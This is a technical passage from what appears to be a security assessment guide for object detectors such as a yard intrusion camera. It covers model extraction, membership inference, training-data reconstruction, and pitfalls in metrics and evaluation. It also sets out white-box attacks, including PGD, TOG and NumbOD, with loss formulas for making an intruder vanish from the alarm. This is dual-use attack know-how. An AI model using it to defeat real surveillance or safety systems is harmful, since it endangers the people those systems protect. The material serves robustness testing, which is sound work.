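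A test report should also give the number of queries. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025), a study of classifiers, also divides this number by the number of images used to train the original model. For the nuImages detectors, 10,000 queries divided by 60,655 training images is 0.16. Training the copies took about 28 hours on two graphics cards, and training the originals took between 81 and 127 hours.

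Watermarking may help an owner prove that a model was extracted, though it doesn't prevent the extraction. The owner plants a backdoor in the model, then looks for its effect in a suspected copy. Li and colleagues argue that their extracted copies would not inherit the watermark, but they didn't test this. *Bounding-box Watermarking* introduced a scheme designed for detectors a year later, so an assessor should ask for the specific watermark to be tested against the specific attack.

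### Was this image in the training set?

Membership inference tests whether a given image was in a model's training data. It can violate the privacy of a person whose photograph a firm used without consent, or help that person prove the firm used it. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) demonstrated the attack on classifiers, including some trained using commercial services from Google and Amazon.

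Park and Kang (2020), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Object Detection Models*, were the first to try membership inference on detectors. A detector tends to place its candidate boxes more consistently on an object from its training images than on a new one. To exploit this, they trained a "shadow" detector on similar data, so they knew which images were in its training set. For each image, they drew the shadow detector's candidates on a black canvas as squares of equal size, with brightness based on the score $s$. Scores of 0.9 and 0.9999 would look almost the same, so they used $-\log(1-s)$, which turns them into 2.30 and 9.21. They trained an image classifier to tell the canvases of training images from the rest, then applied it to the target detector.

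On everyday photographs, the attack was right for 71% of images with SSD300, a one-stage detector, and for 67% with Faster R-CNN. Guessing would give about 50%. The attack reached 90% on a version of SSD300 trained with hardly any variation of the images. That version had largely memorised its data, with a mean average precision of 92 on training images and 59 on new ones. When the shadow model was a Faster R-CNN and the target was an SSD300, accuracy fell to 60%.

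The attack on a pedestrian detector was right 71% of the time, but an attacker who always answered "in the training set" would be right about 68% of the time, because the collection has 614 training images and 288 others. The average of the success rates on training images and on other images, which corrects for this imbalance, was 63%.

Accuracy is a poor measure of this risk, even on balanced data. Suppose an attacker has 10,100 photographs, 100 of which were in the training set. An attack that is right 71% of the time on both groups flags 71 of the 100 as training photographs, but it also flags 2,900 of the other 10,000, so nearly all its flags are wrong. Another attack might flag only 10 of the 100 and 10 of the 10,000. Its accuracy on balanced data would be only 55%, but half its flags would be correct.

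Testers therefore report the true positive rate (the share of training images that the attack identifies) at a low false positive rate (the share of other images that it wrongly identifies as training images). *LeakBoost* (2026) uses this as a main measure and the area under the whole curve of true against false positive rates as a supplement, because much of that curve covers false positive rates too high to matter for privacy. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) evaluated four attacks on classifiers and found that only two worked at low false positive rates. Park and Kang gave no such figure, so it is unknown how well their attack would support an accusation about a single photograph. The test also needs enough images from outside the training set. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a tester should expect one false accusation per thousand of these images, so a few hundred are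 too few to measure the rate.

Park and Kang also tried a defence, differentially private training, which limits each training image's influence on the model and adds noise. The stronger setting made the attack no more accurate than guessing but lowered mean average precision from 74 to 67. The formal limit on privacy loss was about 390 million, far too large to guarantee any privacy, so a better attack might still succeed.

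Making a detector more robust may cause it to leak more information about its training data. The review *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that models trained to resist adversarial perturbations are particularly vulnerable to membership inference, and that this vulnerability increases with robustness. After hardening a detector, an operator should repeat the membership inference test.

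### Rebuilding training images

In model inversion, an attacker tries to recreate the training images. *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compares such attacks by what the interface exposes, what the attacker already knows and what the attacker assumes about likely images. According to *Robust Privacy* (2026), an early attack recovered recognisable faces from confidence scores, and a later one used only labels, changing an image slightly and noting when the label changed. *Network Inversion for Training-Like Data Reconstruction* (Suhail and Sethi, 2024) instead uses the weights of a trained model.

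These results all concern face recognition or other classifiers, and they don't show that anyone can recover a yard photograph from a trained detector. A tester who tries to recover one should compare each reconstruction with the nearest training image and with the nearest image from outside the training set, because a generator can produce a convincing face that belongs to nobody in the training data.

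The evidence for detectors comes from a different situation. In federated learning, several organisations train one model together. Each keeps its images and sends only updates to a central server, and the server may try to work backwards from an update to the image behind it. It searches for an image $x$ that would have produced the same update:

$$\min_x\; d\big(\nabla_\theta L(x,y),\,\nabla_\theta L(x^*,y)\big).$$

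Here $x^*$ is the private image, $\nabla_\theta L$ is the gradient that the organisation shares and $d$ measures the difference between two gradients.

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, ran what they believe is the first such test on detectors, using YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet and the transformer DETR. They made the attack easier by using one image per update and giving the attacker the correct labels. With ordinary training updates, every reconstruction was noise or a weak overall colour. To see why, they moved step by step from noise towards the private image and compared each step with ten random steps of the same size. At 88 to 97% of the points they checked, depending on the detector, a random step brought the image's update closer to the real one than the step towards the private image did, so matching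 the update did not reliably guide the search towards that image.

The attack recovered a faint outline of a training image from YOLOv8-nano when the model's normalisation layers used fixed statistics during the update, which is not how people normally train it. The attack worked only with double-precision arithmetic, so a tester using the usual single precision would have wrongly concluded that the model was safe. Valadi and colleagues excluded servers that tamper with the model and attackers who have an image generator trained on similar data, either of which could recover more.

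### How much the interface gives away

The amount of detail a detector returns affects both attacks that try to change its output and attacks that try to extract confidential information about it. If a small change to an image lowers a pedestrian's score from 0.62 to 0.60, an attacker who sees the scores knows that the change helped and can build on it. If the interface returns only "person", the attacker sees no difference until the score crosses the threshold. *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack* (2022) uses such score changes and needs only the final boxes and the top score for each.

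| | All boxes with scores | Labels only | Alarm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for a change that hides an object | Each small gain is visible | Only success or failure is visible, though timing may reveal more | One yes or no per attempt |
| Extraction | Shown on detectors with 10,000 queries | Possible if boxes come with the labels; with class names alone, shown on classifiers | No boxes to train on |
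| Membership inference | Shown on older detectors | Shown on classifiers | No test on detectors |
| Reconstruction | Shown on classifiers | Shown on classifiers | No test on detectors |

"All boxes" means different things in different studies. Park and Kang assumed that the attacker could turn off non-maximum suppression (NMS), which removes duplicate boxes, and lower the score threshold to 0.01. A service that applies NMS and a threshold of 0.25 returns far fewer boxes, and Park and Kang's results don't show that the attack would still work against it.

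Hiding or rounding the scores gives only limited protection. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), rounding a classifier's scores to four or five decimal places had no effect on extraction, and removing them made extraction much harder but still possible. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) also found that hiding part of a classifier's list of scores made little difference.

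Detectors with NMS can also leak information through their running time. An object with high scores usually has more candidates above the threshold, so NMS takes longer. Biton, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference*, measured a correlation of 0.83 between the number of candidates and the running time of NMS in YOLOv3. The correlation rose to 0.90 when they tiled 49 copies of the object into one image, and was only slightly lower over a network. In a test on 280 images, an attack guided by timing hid objects with smaller changes to the image than one that used only whether the detector had found them.

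They also used timing to test whether a whole set of images had been in the training data. After tiling, 6.8% of training images took at least 75 seconds in NMS, against 2.9% of other images. The gap is too small to show whether a single photograph was in the training data, but it could be enough for a large set. A real-time system would never allow runs of 75 seconds, so the figures don't carry over to the yard camera. To hide the leak, random delays would have to be about as long as the timing differences, and making every run take as long as the slowest would be impractical. A detector without NMS avoids this leak, so the operator of a YOLO26 product has another reason to check which head it uses.

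An outsider gets only one result from the yard's alarm per crossing, so an attack that needs 10,000 queries is impractical. This protection disappears if the same detector also feeds a web page that shows live boxes and scores, or if the attacker can read the logs or buy an identical camera. The assessor should list every place where the detector's output appears and run the leakage tests on the most detailed output that each attacker can access.

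## Choosing what to measure

The operator of the yard camera wants to know how often someone can cross without setting off the alarm. Studies of attacks usually report a drop in mean average precision (mAP) or an attack success rate instead. Definitions of both vary between papers. mAP can also stay the same when an attack lowers all of a detector's confidence scores below the threshold for reporting an object, as long as their ranking doesn't change.

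### Precision, recall and average precision

Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

Here $TP$ is the number of correct boxes, $FP$ the number of false ones and $FN$ the number of missed objects. A correct box has the right class and enough overlap (IoU) with a real object. A higher score threshold removes boxes, so it can lower recall but not raise it, and it usually raises precision.

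Average precision (AP) covers all score thresholds at once. For one class, the evaluation software sorts the boxes from the whole test set by score, works down the list and computes precision and recall after each box. Precision jumps up and down along the way. To smooth the curve, as *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) explains, the software replaces the precision at each recall level $r$ with the highest precision at that level or any higher one:

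$$p_{\text{interp}}(r)=\max_{r'\ge r}p(r').$$

AP is the area under the smoothed curve, and mAP is the mean of AP over the classes.

Suppose the test set contains three people and the detector returns four boxes.

| Box | Score | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.95 | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| Correct | 0.90 | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| False | 0.60 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Correct | 0.50 | 3/4 | 3/3 |

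The smoothed precision is 1 for the first two thirds of recall and 0.75 for the last third, so AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3, or 0.92. An attack could change this output in several ways. The last column applies when the operator has set the score threshold to 0.70.

| Change | AP | What the detector reports at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | Two people |
| A false box at 0.99 is added | 0.64 | Two people and a false box |
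| The box at 0.95 disappears | 0.56 | One person |
| The scores fall to 0.65, 0.62, 0.40 and 0.30 | 0.92 | Nothing |

The attack in the last row blinds the detector without changing AP, because AP depends only on the order of the scores. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) illustrates the same problem with two sets of predictions that differ only in their scores. A deployed detector uses a single score threshold, and AP doesn't show where to set it. *LRP* mentions a real-time system that used a threshold of 0.8 to reach 12 frames a second.

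AP can also stay unchanged when an attack causes many false alarms. Adding fifty false boxes with a score of 0.45 to the example leaves AP at 0.92, because they all rank below the last correct box. The yard camera would report all fifty, since its threshold is 0.40. False boxes lower AP when they rank above correct ones. *Beyond mAP* (2022) gives an example in which a detector returns ten boxes for ten objects and one box is false. AP is 0.81 if the false box has the highest score and 0.90 if it has the lowest.

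Averaging over classes also hides large drops in a single class. If AP for "person" falls from 0.80 to zero, mAP over COCO's 80 classes falls by only 0.01. An assessor of the yard camera therefore needs the AP for "person" alone.

Authors also use the name mAP for different quantities. Winter and colleagues compute it at a single IoU threshold of 0.5, while Nguyen and colleagues reserve the name for an average over several thresholds. COCO's version averages over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, according to *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018). If an attack shifts every box of a perfect detector by a fifth of the box's width, each box's IoU falls to 0.67. mAP at a threshold of 0.5 stays at 1, but COCO's version falls to 0.4 because the boxes pass only four of the ten thresholds, 0.50 to 0.65.

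The mAP figure also depends on the software used to compute it. Padilla, Netto and da Silva point out in *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms* that two ways of interpolating the curve give different results. In the example above, reading the curve at only eleven recall levels gives 0.91 instead of 0.92. A copy of COCO's evaluation code on the model-sharing site Hugging Face uses 101 levels and by default considers at most 100 boxes per image, so if an attack produced thousands of boxes in an image, most would not count toward the score. Before comparing two mAP figures, an assessor should check that the same code and settings produced both.

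### Measures for each kind of failure

A drop in mAP shows that detection got worse, but not which errors the attack caused. Each outcome of an attack therefore needs a separate count, taken at the score threshold the system uses in practice.

| Outcome | Measure |
|---|---|
| Vanishing | Miss rate: share of real objects without a box |
| Fabrication | False boxes per image |
| Mislabelling | Share of real objects whose box has the wrong class |
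| Misplaced box | Share of real objects whose right-class box overlaps them too little |
| Slowdown | Processing time per image, and share of images that take longer than the system allows |

Armory's *metrics package*, part of a software library for robustness tests, has ready-made versions of several of these. Its true positive rate is the share of real objects that get a box with the right label, and its misclassification rate is the share that get a box with a wrong one. The disappearance rate is whatever remains:

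$$\text{disappearance}=1-\text{true positive rate}-\text{misclassification rate}.$$

Armory counts a box as a "hallucination" if it doesn't overlap any real object enough, and reports the number of hallucinations per image. By default, both the IoU and the score must exceed 0.5. A person whom the yard detector finds with a score of 0.45 would therefore count as vanished even though the alarm would sound, so the tester should lower the score threshold to 0.40. The tester should also check how the code treats an object that receives both a right and a wrong label. Such objects were common in the backdoor tests by Dunnett and colleagues, and the written definitions would count them as both correctly and wrongly labelled.

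False boxes per image is a safer measure than the "false positive rate", which has two meanings. Nguyen and colleagues divide the number of false boxes by the sum of false boxes and true negatives, but nobody can count all the places in an image where a detector correctly reported nothing. Winter and colleagues divide the number of false boxes by the total number of predictions. By that definition, a detector that returns eight correct boxes and two false ones has a rate of 20%. If an attack hides six of the correct boxes, the rate rises to 50% even though the attack added no false ones.

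Some studies of vanishing attacks report a "blind degree", which Nguyen and colleagues define at two levels. The image-level value is the share of images in which the detector still finds at least one object, and the object-level value is the average number of objects it finds per image. Despite the name, lower values mean the detector is more blind.

Winter and colleagues introduced two measures to separate errors of position from errors of class. The first, AP_loc, is average precision with all classes merged into one, so it ignores wrong labels. The second is the classification success ratio,

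$$\text{CSR}=\frac{\sum_c TP_c}{N_{GT}},$$

where $TP_c$ is the number of objects of class $c$ that the detector both found and labelled correctly, and $N_{GT}$ is the number of real objects. For each object, only the highest-scoring box with enough overlap counts.

The ratio's denominator includes missed objects, so a vanishing attack lowers it too, although they describe it as independent of failures to locate an object. Suppose a detector finds and labels 100 people perfectly. One attack relabels 40 of them as dogs, and another hides 40. CSR is 0.60 in both cases, while AP_loc stays at 1 after the first attack and falls to 0.60 after the second, so the two measures need to be read together. To measure labelling alone, a tester can divide the number of correctly labelled objects by the number of objects found, which gives 60/100 for the first attack and 60/60 for the second.

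The benchmark shows the expected pattern for EBAD, a mislabelling attack that cut YOLOv3's CSR by 51% and its AP_loc by about 20%. But the benchmark's AP_loc and CSR figures for FCOS match those for Mask R-CNN to the last decimal place, even though the two detectors are very different and their mAP figures differ. This is probably a copying error, and an assessor shouldn't rely on the AP_loc or CSR figures for either detector.

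CSR overstates the detector's failures in the yard. If the highest-scoring box on an intruder is "dog" at 0.8 and a second is "person" at 0.6, CSR records a failure even though the "person" box still counts towards the alarm.

Processing time should be judged against a deadline. Nguyen and colleagues cite a minimum of 10 frames a second for fast objects such as traffic and 2 to 3 for people walking through an area. At 10 frames a second, the detector has to finish each image within 100 milliseconds. If 95 images out of 100 take 42 milliseconds and five take 400, the average is about 60 milliseconds, well within the limit, but one image in twenty is late. The tester should therefore report the slowest images as well as the average, name the hardware and include non-maximum suppression (NMS) in the timing. Recording how many boxes reach NMS also helps show whether a slowdown comes from that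 step.

### Why attack success rates rarely compare

An attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attack met a stated criterion. The table gives the criteria for four published attacks. Nguyen and colleagues describe the criterion for DPAttack, and Winter and colleagues describe the other three.

| Attack | Aim | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| EBAD | Mislabelling | The chosen object in the image gets the attacker's label, on a box with an IoU above 0.3 |
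| ASC | Vanishing | No correct box remains; a correct one needs an IoU above 0.5 and a score above a threshold that depends on the detector |
| DPAttack | Vanishing | No box at all remains in the image |
| ShiftAttack | Misplaced boxes | The object has no correct box but does have a misplaced one with the right label |

If an attack hides four of the five people in each of ten images, its success rate is 80% counted by person, 0% by DPAttack's criterion, and 100% by a criterion that requires at least one hidden person per image. The IoU threshold also matters. A wrongly labelled box that is too far right by a fifth of its width and too low by a fifth of its height has an IoU of 0.47, so it counts as a success at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.5.

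Results also depend on how a study counts objects that the detector misses even without an attack. Suppose the detector finds 80 of 100 people in clean images and, under attack, only 20 of those 80. The attack hid 60 of the 80 people it could have hidden, or 75%. Counting every missed person as a success gives 80%, and measuring the fall in recall gives 60 percentage points. HEART's *Evaluation Metrics* uses "robust" for performance on all samples and "adversarial" for performance on only those that the model got right before the attack.

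A success rate is therefore useful only with its full definition. The tester should state:

- whether a trial is an object, an image or a whole crossing
- the IoU and score thresholds
- whether objects missed without the attack count
- whether one remaining correct box cancels the success
- how many attempts the attacker had at each trial

An assessor who has the raw boxes and scores from two studies could apply the same criterion to both, but can seldom do so with only the percentages reported in the papers.

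### What the attack costs

A high success rate is weak evidence of real risk if the attack needs more changes, queries or time than a real attacker could manage. HEART's documentation recommends reporting performance as a function of the attack's effort. For example, a tester can run a pixel attack at several perturbation budgets and plot the miss rate against the budget.

The size of a perturbation $\delta$ has several measures. The largest change to any colour value, $\|\delta\|_\infty$, is the usual budget. $\|\delta\|_0$ counts the pixels changed, and

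$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$$

depends on all the changes together. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) uses the mean squared change, MSE:

$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}.$$

A higher PSNR means a smaller change. Nguyen and colleagues divide the sum of the squared changes by the number of pixels instead of the number of colour values, which lowers the PSNR of a colour image by 4.8 decibels.

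These measures can rank the same two attacks in opposite orders. A 640 by 640 image has 1,228,800 colour values. If one attack changes all of them by 7 and another changes 1% of them by 50, then:

| | All values by 7 | 1% of values by 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change | 7 | 50 |
| $\|\delta\|_2$ | 7,760 | 5,543 |
| PSNR | 31.2 dB | 34.2 dB |

The first attack looks much smaller by its largest change, and the second looks smaller by the other two.

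None of these measures takes account of where the changes are, though noise is easier to see in a clear sky than in gravel. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of the original image $x$ and the altered image $x'$. In its simplest form it is the product

$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{2\mu\mu'+k_l}{\mu^2+\mu'^2+k_l}\cdot\frac{2\sigma\sigma'+k_c}{\sigma^2+\sigma'^2+k_c}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{xx'}+k_s}{\sigma\sigma'+k_s},$$

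where $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the average pixel values of the two images, $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ their standard deviations, $\sigma_{xx'}$ their covariance, and the $k$ terms small constants. Identical images score 1.

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) feeds both images to a neural network trained to classify images and measures the distance between the features the network computes for each. Identical images score 0. Earlier research found that these distances agree better with people's judgements than the older measures do.

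Winter and colleagues measured several attacks on photographs from VOC2007, a standard test collection. The figures in the table are averages. The OSFD attack distorts the features inside a detector.

| Attack | Largest change | $\|\delta\|_2$ | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSFD, computed on YOLOv3 | 7 | 8,256 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| EBAD, limit of 10 | 10 | 4,224 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| EBAD, limit of 30 | 30 | 12,339 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
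| Phantom Sponges | 90 | 9,746 | 0.74 | 0.23 |

OSFD had the lowest maximum change of any attack, but by LPIPS it distorted the images almost twice as much as EBAD with a limit of 10 (the main text gives OSFD's LPIPS score as 0.19). Phantom Sponges had a maximum change three times that of EBAD with a limit of 30, but its LPIPS score was much lower. Winter and colleagues conclude that LPIPS is the best of the measures they tried.

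The comparison may exaggerate OSFD's distortion. OSFD resizes each image before attacking it. Winter and colleagues measured the largest change to any colour value at that size, but resized the images back before computing the other measures. VOC2007 photographs are at most 500 by 500 pixels, or 750,000 colour values, so changes of no more than 7 per value could not give a $\|\delta\|_2$ above about 6,060. The average of 8,256 must therefore include larger differences, which the resizing probably caused. The resizing may also account for some of the LPIPS score. To find out how much, a tester could resize an unattacked photograph in the same way and measure the LPIPS between it and the original.

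Winter and colleagues found perturbations hardly visible below an LPIPS of about 0.2 and clearly visible above 0.3, but they present this as their own impression, not the result of a viewer study. The scores also vary a good deal between images, with a standard deviation of 0.07 for EBAD at a limit of 10 and 0.08 for OSFD. If the attack has to escape a guard's notice, the better test is to show guards the altered video on their usual monitor.

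The size of an adversarial patch is hard to interpret unless it is given relative to the image or the object. A patch 30 pixels square covers 0.2% of a 640 by 640 pixel image, but 8% of the bounding box of a person 60 pixels wide and 180 high. For a patch on clothing, the share of the object is more informative, and the tester should also report the printed size in centimetres and the distance from the camera.

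Published query counts need similar care. In an evaluation that Nguyen and colleagues cite, the DAG and R-AP attacks used 50 to 100 queries each, and Daedalus used more than 600. These counts include requests for the model's gradients, so they don't apply to an attacker who sees only the detector's output boxes.

Computing time determines whether an attacker can alter live video. On an NVIDIA TITAN RTX graphics card, EBAD took 17 seconds per image, OSFD took 44, and CAA, another mislabelling attack, took 84. The yard camera delivers a new frame every tenth of a second, so these attacks are too slow to alter its live video, though they could still alter stored images. Phantom Sponges avoids this delay because the attacker computes one perturbation in advance and adds it to every frame. UEA, another attack in the evaluation that Nguyen and colleagues cite, uses a trained generator and needs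 at most 0.05 seconds per image.

### Controls

Every test needs a measurement of the detector's performance on the same images without the attack. HEART's *DoD Tutorial* describes the library as an open-source IBM Research project built on the older Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Its evaluation procedure starts with this clean measurement and then repeats it under attack. The metrics package in HEART's documentation includes mAP for detectors but no counts of vanished or invented objects. The library's guidance recommends those counts, so a tester would have to get them elsewhere.

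The example for mAP in that documentation also shows how the choice of ground truth can mislead. It runs the transformer detector DETR on five COCO images, keeps the boxes that score above 0.9 and treats them as the truth. Clean mAP is then 1 by construction. Any lower-scoring boxes that DETR returns don't reduce it because they rank below all the "true" ones. This quickly measures how much an attack changes the output when the images are unlabelled, but it can't show how well the detector worked before the attack. mAP also falls if an attack removes one of the detector's confident mistakes.

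Testers need controls besides clean images to tell why an attack worked. Noise of any kind may confuse a detector, so a pixel attack needs a control with random noise of the same size. For a budget of 10, the tester can raise or lower every colour value by 10 at random. A patch attack needs a control with a plain patch of the same size in the same place, because the attack may work just by covering part of the person.

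Suppose a detector misses 10 of 200 people in clean images, 40 when each wears a plain grey panel, and 120 when the panel carries the adversarial pattern. The attack's miss rate of 60% is the figure to use when estimating how often an intruder gets through. The pattern adds only 40 percentage points of that, because the plain panel already produces a miss rate of 20%. Anyone can make a plain panel from cardboard, and a defence that recognises computed patterns would not reduce its miss rate.

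The clean score also affects comparisons between detectors. If an attack lowers one detector's mAP from 0.80 to 0.60 and another's from 0.60 to 0.48, the second loses a smaller share of its clean score (20% against 25%), but the first still performs better under attack. Nguyen and colleagues therefore include performance under attack as a separate measure. They also suggest measuring effective robustness, which is a detector's performance under attack minus what would be expected under attack from a detector with the same clean score. When there are several attacks, they allow using either the average or the worst result. The worst result is more relevant if the attacker can choose among the attacks.

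### How many trials are enough

A small test can easily miss an attack that works now and then. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of no success in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result at the usual one-sided 95% level:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

After 0 successes in 30 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit below 5% takes 59 trials without a success, and lowering it below 1% takes 299. With 12 successes in 30 trials, the estimate is 40%, but the 95% interval runs from about 25% to 58%. Such a test could not distinguish an attack that works a third of the time from one that works half the time.

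The formula needs independent trials, and frames of the same walk are not independent. If a shirt hides its wearer in one frame, it will probably do so in the next, a tenth of a second later. A rough correction for $n$ frames that come in groups of $m$ is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between frames in a group. Thirty crossings of 200 frames each make 6,000 frames. With a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as 60 independent ones. More crossings, with different people and in different weather, would add far more than a faster camera. Several people in one digitally altered image are also linked, because they share the same perturbation.

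Picking the best of many attacks and reporting its success rate from the same trials overstates how well it works. For example, a tester might try fifty patterns that have no effect on a detector, which misses a person 10% of the time whatever they wear. With 30 independent trials per pattern, there is a 73% chance that at least one pattern will get seven or more misses, an apparent success rate of at least 23%. The tester should pick the best pattern on one set of trials and measure its success rate on a new set.

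## Testing with altered image pixels when the model is fully known

An assessor usually tests first against the insider who has the yard detector's weights. If the detector still finds people after the insider has made the best changes that the perturbation budget allows, a stranger with the same budget is unlikely to do better. This holds only for that kind of change, so a detector that withstands changes of 8 steps per colour value may still miss someone wearing a patch printed in any colours.

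A successful attack proves that the detector has a weakness, but a failed attack may only mean that the tester ran it badly. In one published evaluation of Faster R-CNN, the strongest white-box attack cut the detector's accuracy by just over half. In another, the strongest attack cut it by more than 99% with a smaller budget. The tester's main job is therefore to make the attack strong enough that its failure would be evidence of robustness.

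In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf of the Dutch research organisation TNO list ways an attacker could get hold of a military detector's weights, including insiders at partner organisations, theft and reverse engineering of hardware. The attacker would then need access only to the camera or its output stream. They consider such an attack unlikely but potentially severe. Replaying video of an empty yard would be simpler, but a guard might notice that a lorry parked an hour ago has disappeared, whereas a faint perturbation leaves the lorry in view.

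### Projected gradient descent

The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows:

1. Choose a loss that is small when the detector makes the wanted error.
2. Run the detector on the current image and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value.
3. Move every colour value one small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Clip the result, so that no value is further from the original than the budget allows or outside the range from 0 to 255.
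5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the detector makes the error or the iterations run out.

In symbols, one round is

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\big[x_t-\alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_t}L^*(x_t)\big)\big],$$

where $x_t$ is the image after $t$ rounds, $L^*$ the chosen loss, $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}$ the clipping.

In *TOG*, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) used ten rounds, with a step of 0.008 and a limit of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2 and 8 on the colour scale from 0 to 255. Suppose a colour value in the intruder's coat starts at 120 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards. The value rises to 122, 124, 126 and then 128. The fifth step would take it to 130, so clipping returns it to 128. If the gradient then changes direction, the next step lowers it to 126.

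The sign function discards the size of the gradient, so values that barely affect the loss change as much as values that affect it strongly. This suits a budget that limits each value separately. If changing any one value by one colour step in the right direction reduces the loss by only 0.000001, changing all 1,228,800 values of a 640 by 640 image by two steps reduces it by about 2.5.

That estimate assumes a constant gradient, but the gradient changes with the image, so PGD recomputes it in every round. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single large step instead. In *NumbOD* (2025), Zhou, Li and colleagues tested both on Faster R-CNN with a limit of 8/255. Mean average precision (mAP) at an IoU of 0.5 fell from 51.0% to 17.8% with FGSM and to 4.0% with PGD.

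### A loss for each outcome

To make objects vanish, the attacker can use the detector's own training loss and declare that the correct answer is an empty image. With no true objects, the classification and location terms drop out, leaving

$$L_{\text{vanish}}=-\sum_i\log(1-\hat o_i),$$

where $\hat o_i$ is the objectness of candidate $i$. The sum covers every candidate, so the attack also pushes down the duplicates that would otherwise replace the best box.

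Fabrication uses the same expression with the opposite sign. The attacker maximises $L_{\text{vanish}}$, which raises the objectness of candidates on empty background.

To make the detector mislabel objects, the attacker keeps the boxes it found, replaces their labels and alters the pixels to minimise the training loss for this false answer. The location and objectness terms stay in the loss so that an object, such as a stop sign, keeps its box while its label changes. When Chow and colleagues tested this on YOLOv3, using each object's second most probable class as the false label cut mAP on COCO from 54.9% to 7.0%, and using the least probable class cut it to 0.9%.

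An untargeted attack maximises the whole training loss for the correct answer and accepts any error that results. *TOG* calls this attack "fabrication", but *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, by the same group later in 2020, calls it "untargeted" and uses "fabrication" for raising objectness alone. An assessor who reads a figure for "TOG-fabrication" therefore needs to see the formula behind it.

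For detectors without an objectness score, the loss has to use the class scores instead. For the yard camera, only the "person" score matters, and only while it is at least 0.40. A tester could minimise

$$L_{\text{yard}}=\sum_i\max(0,\;s_i-0.35),$$

where $s_i$ is the "person" score of each candidate on the intruder. A candidate below 0.35 adds nothing, so the attack concentrates on those that could still set off the alarm. The gap between 0.35 and 0.40 leaves room for scores to rise slightly when software saves the altered image in whole numbers.

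### From DAG to NumbOD

Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), an early attack on detectors, worked on two-stage models. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017) introduced it. The attack gives each proposal $t_n$ a random wrong label $l'_n$ in place of its true label $l_n$. In each round it takes the set $T$ of proposals that the detector still classifies correctly and moves the image along

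$$r=\nabla_x\sum_{n\in T}\big[f_{l'_n}(x,t_n)-f_{l_n}(x,t_n)\big],$$

where $f_c$ is the raw score for class $c$. This raises the wrong scores and lowers the right ones. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the loop runs for 150 rounds on detectors.

In the attacker's copy of the detector, DAG also raises the overlap threshold for non-maximum suppression (NMS) in the proposal step to 0.90, so that far more proposals remain and the attack can work on all of them. Chow and colleagues point out that DAG therefore can't directly attack a one-stage detector, which has no proposals.

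TOG (targeted objectness gradient) avoids this restriction by using the training loss. The table gives mAP in percent for a limit of about 8/255. VOC is an older collection of test photographs with 20 classes, and "universal" means that one perturbation was used for all images.

| Detector and images | No attack | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabelling, least probable class | Universal vanishing |
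|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, VOC | 83.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 14.2 |
| SSD512, VOC | 79.8 | 9.9 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 46.2 |
| YOLOv3, COCO | 54.9 | 0.5 | 5.9 | 0.9 | 12.7 |

The result has held for later detectors. NumbOD shifts the predicted boxes towards the top left corner of the image, lowers the score of each true class and raises the score for background. It also concentrates the changes in fine texture. With a limit of 8/255 and 50 rounds, it reduced all nine detectors in the study to below 6% mAP on COCO. YOLOv5 fell from 53.3% to 0.6%, and the transformer Deformable DETR from 60.8% to 1.7%. Transformer detectors may resist perturbations computed on other models, but this does not protect them from an attacker who has their weights.

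PGD needs a loss with a usable gradient, which the training loss of any neural detector provides, and TOG is PGD with such a loss. Zhou and colleagues therefore seem to overstate their case when they claim that PGD can't be applied directly to one-stage detectors and that TOG can't attack newer designs such as Sparse R-CNN. The comparison table in *NumbOD* has no PGD result for the one-stage detector VFNet, but the missing result isn't evidence that VFNet resists PGD.

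### One perturbation for every image

A perturbation computed for one frame may fail on the next. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker computes from many images in advance and then adds to each new one:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}L^*(x_n+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon.$$

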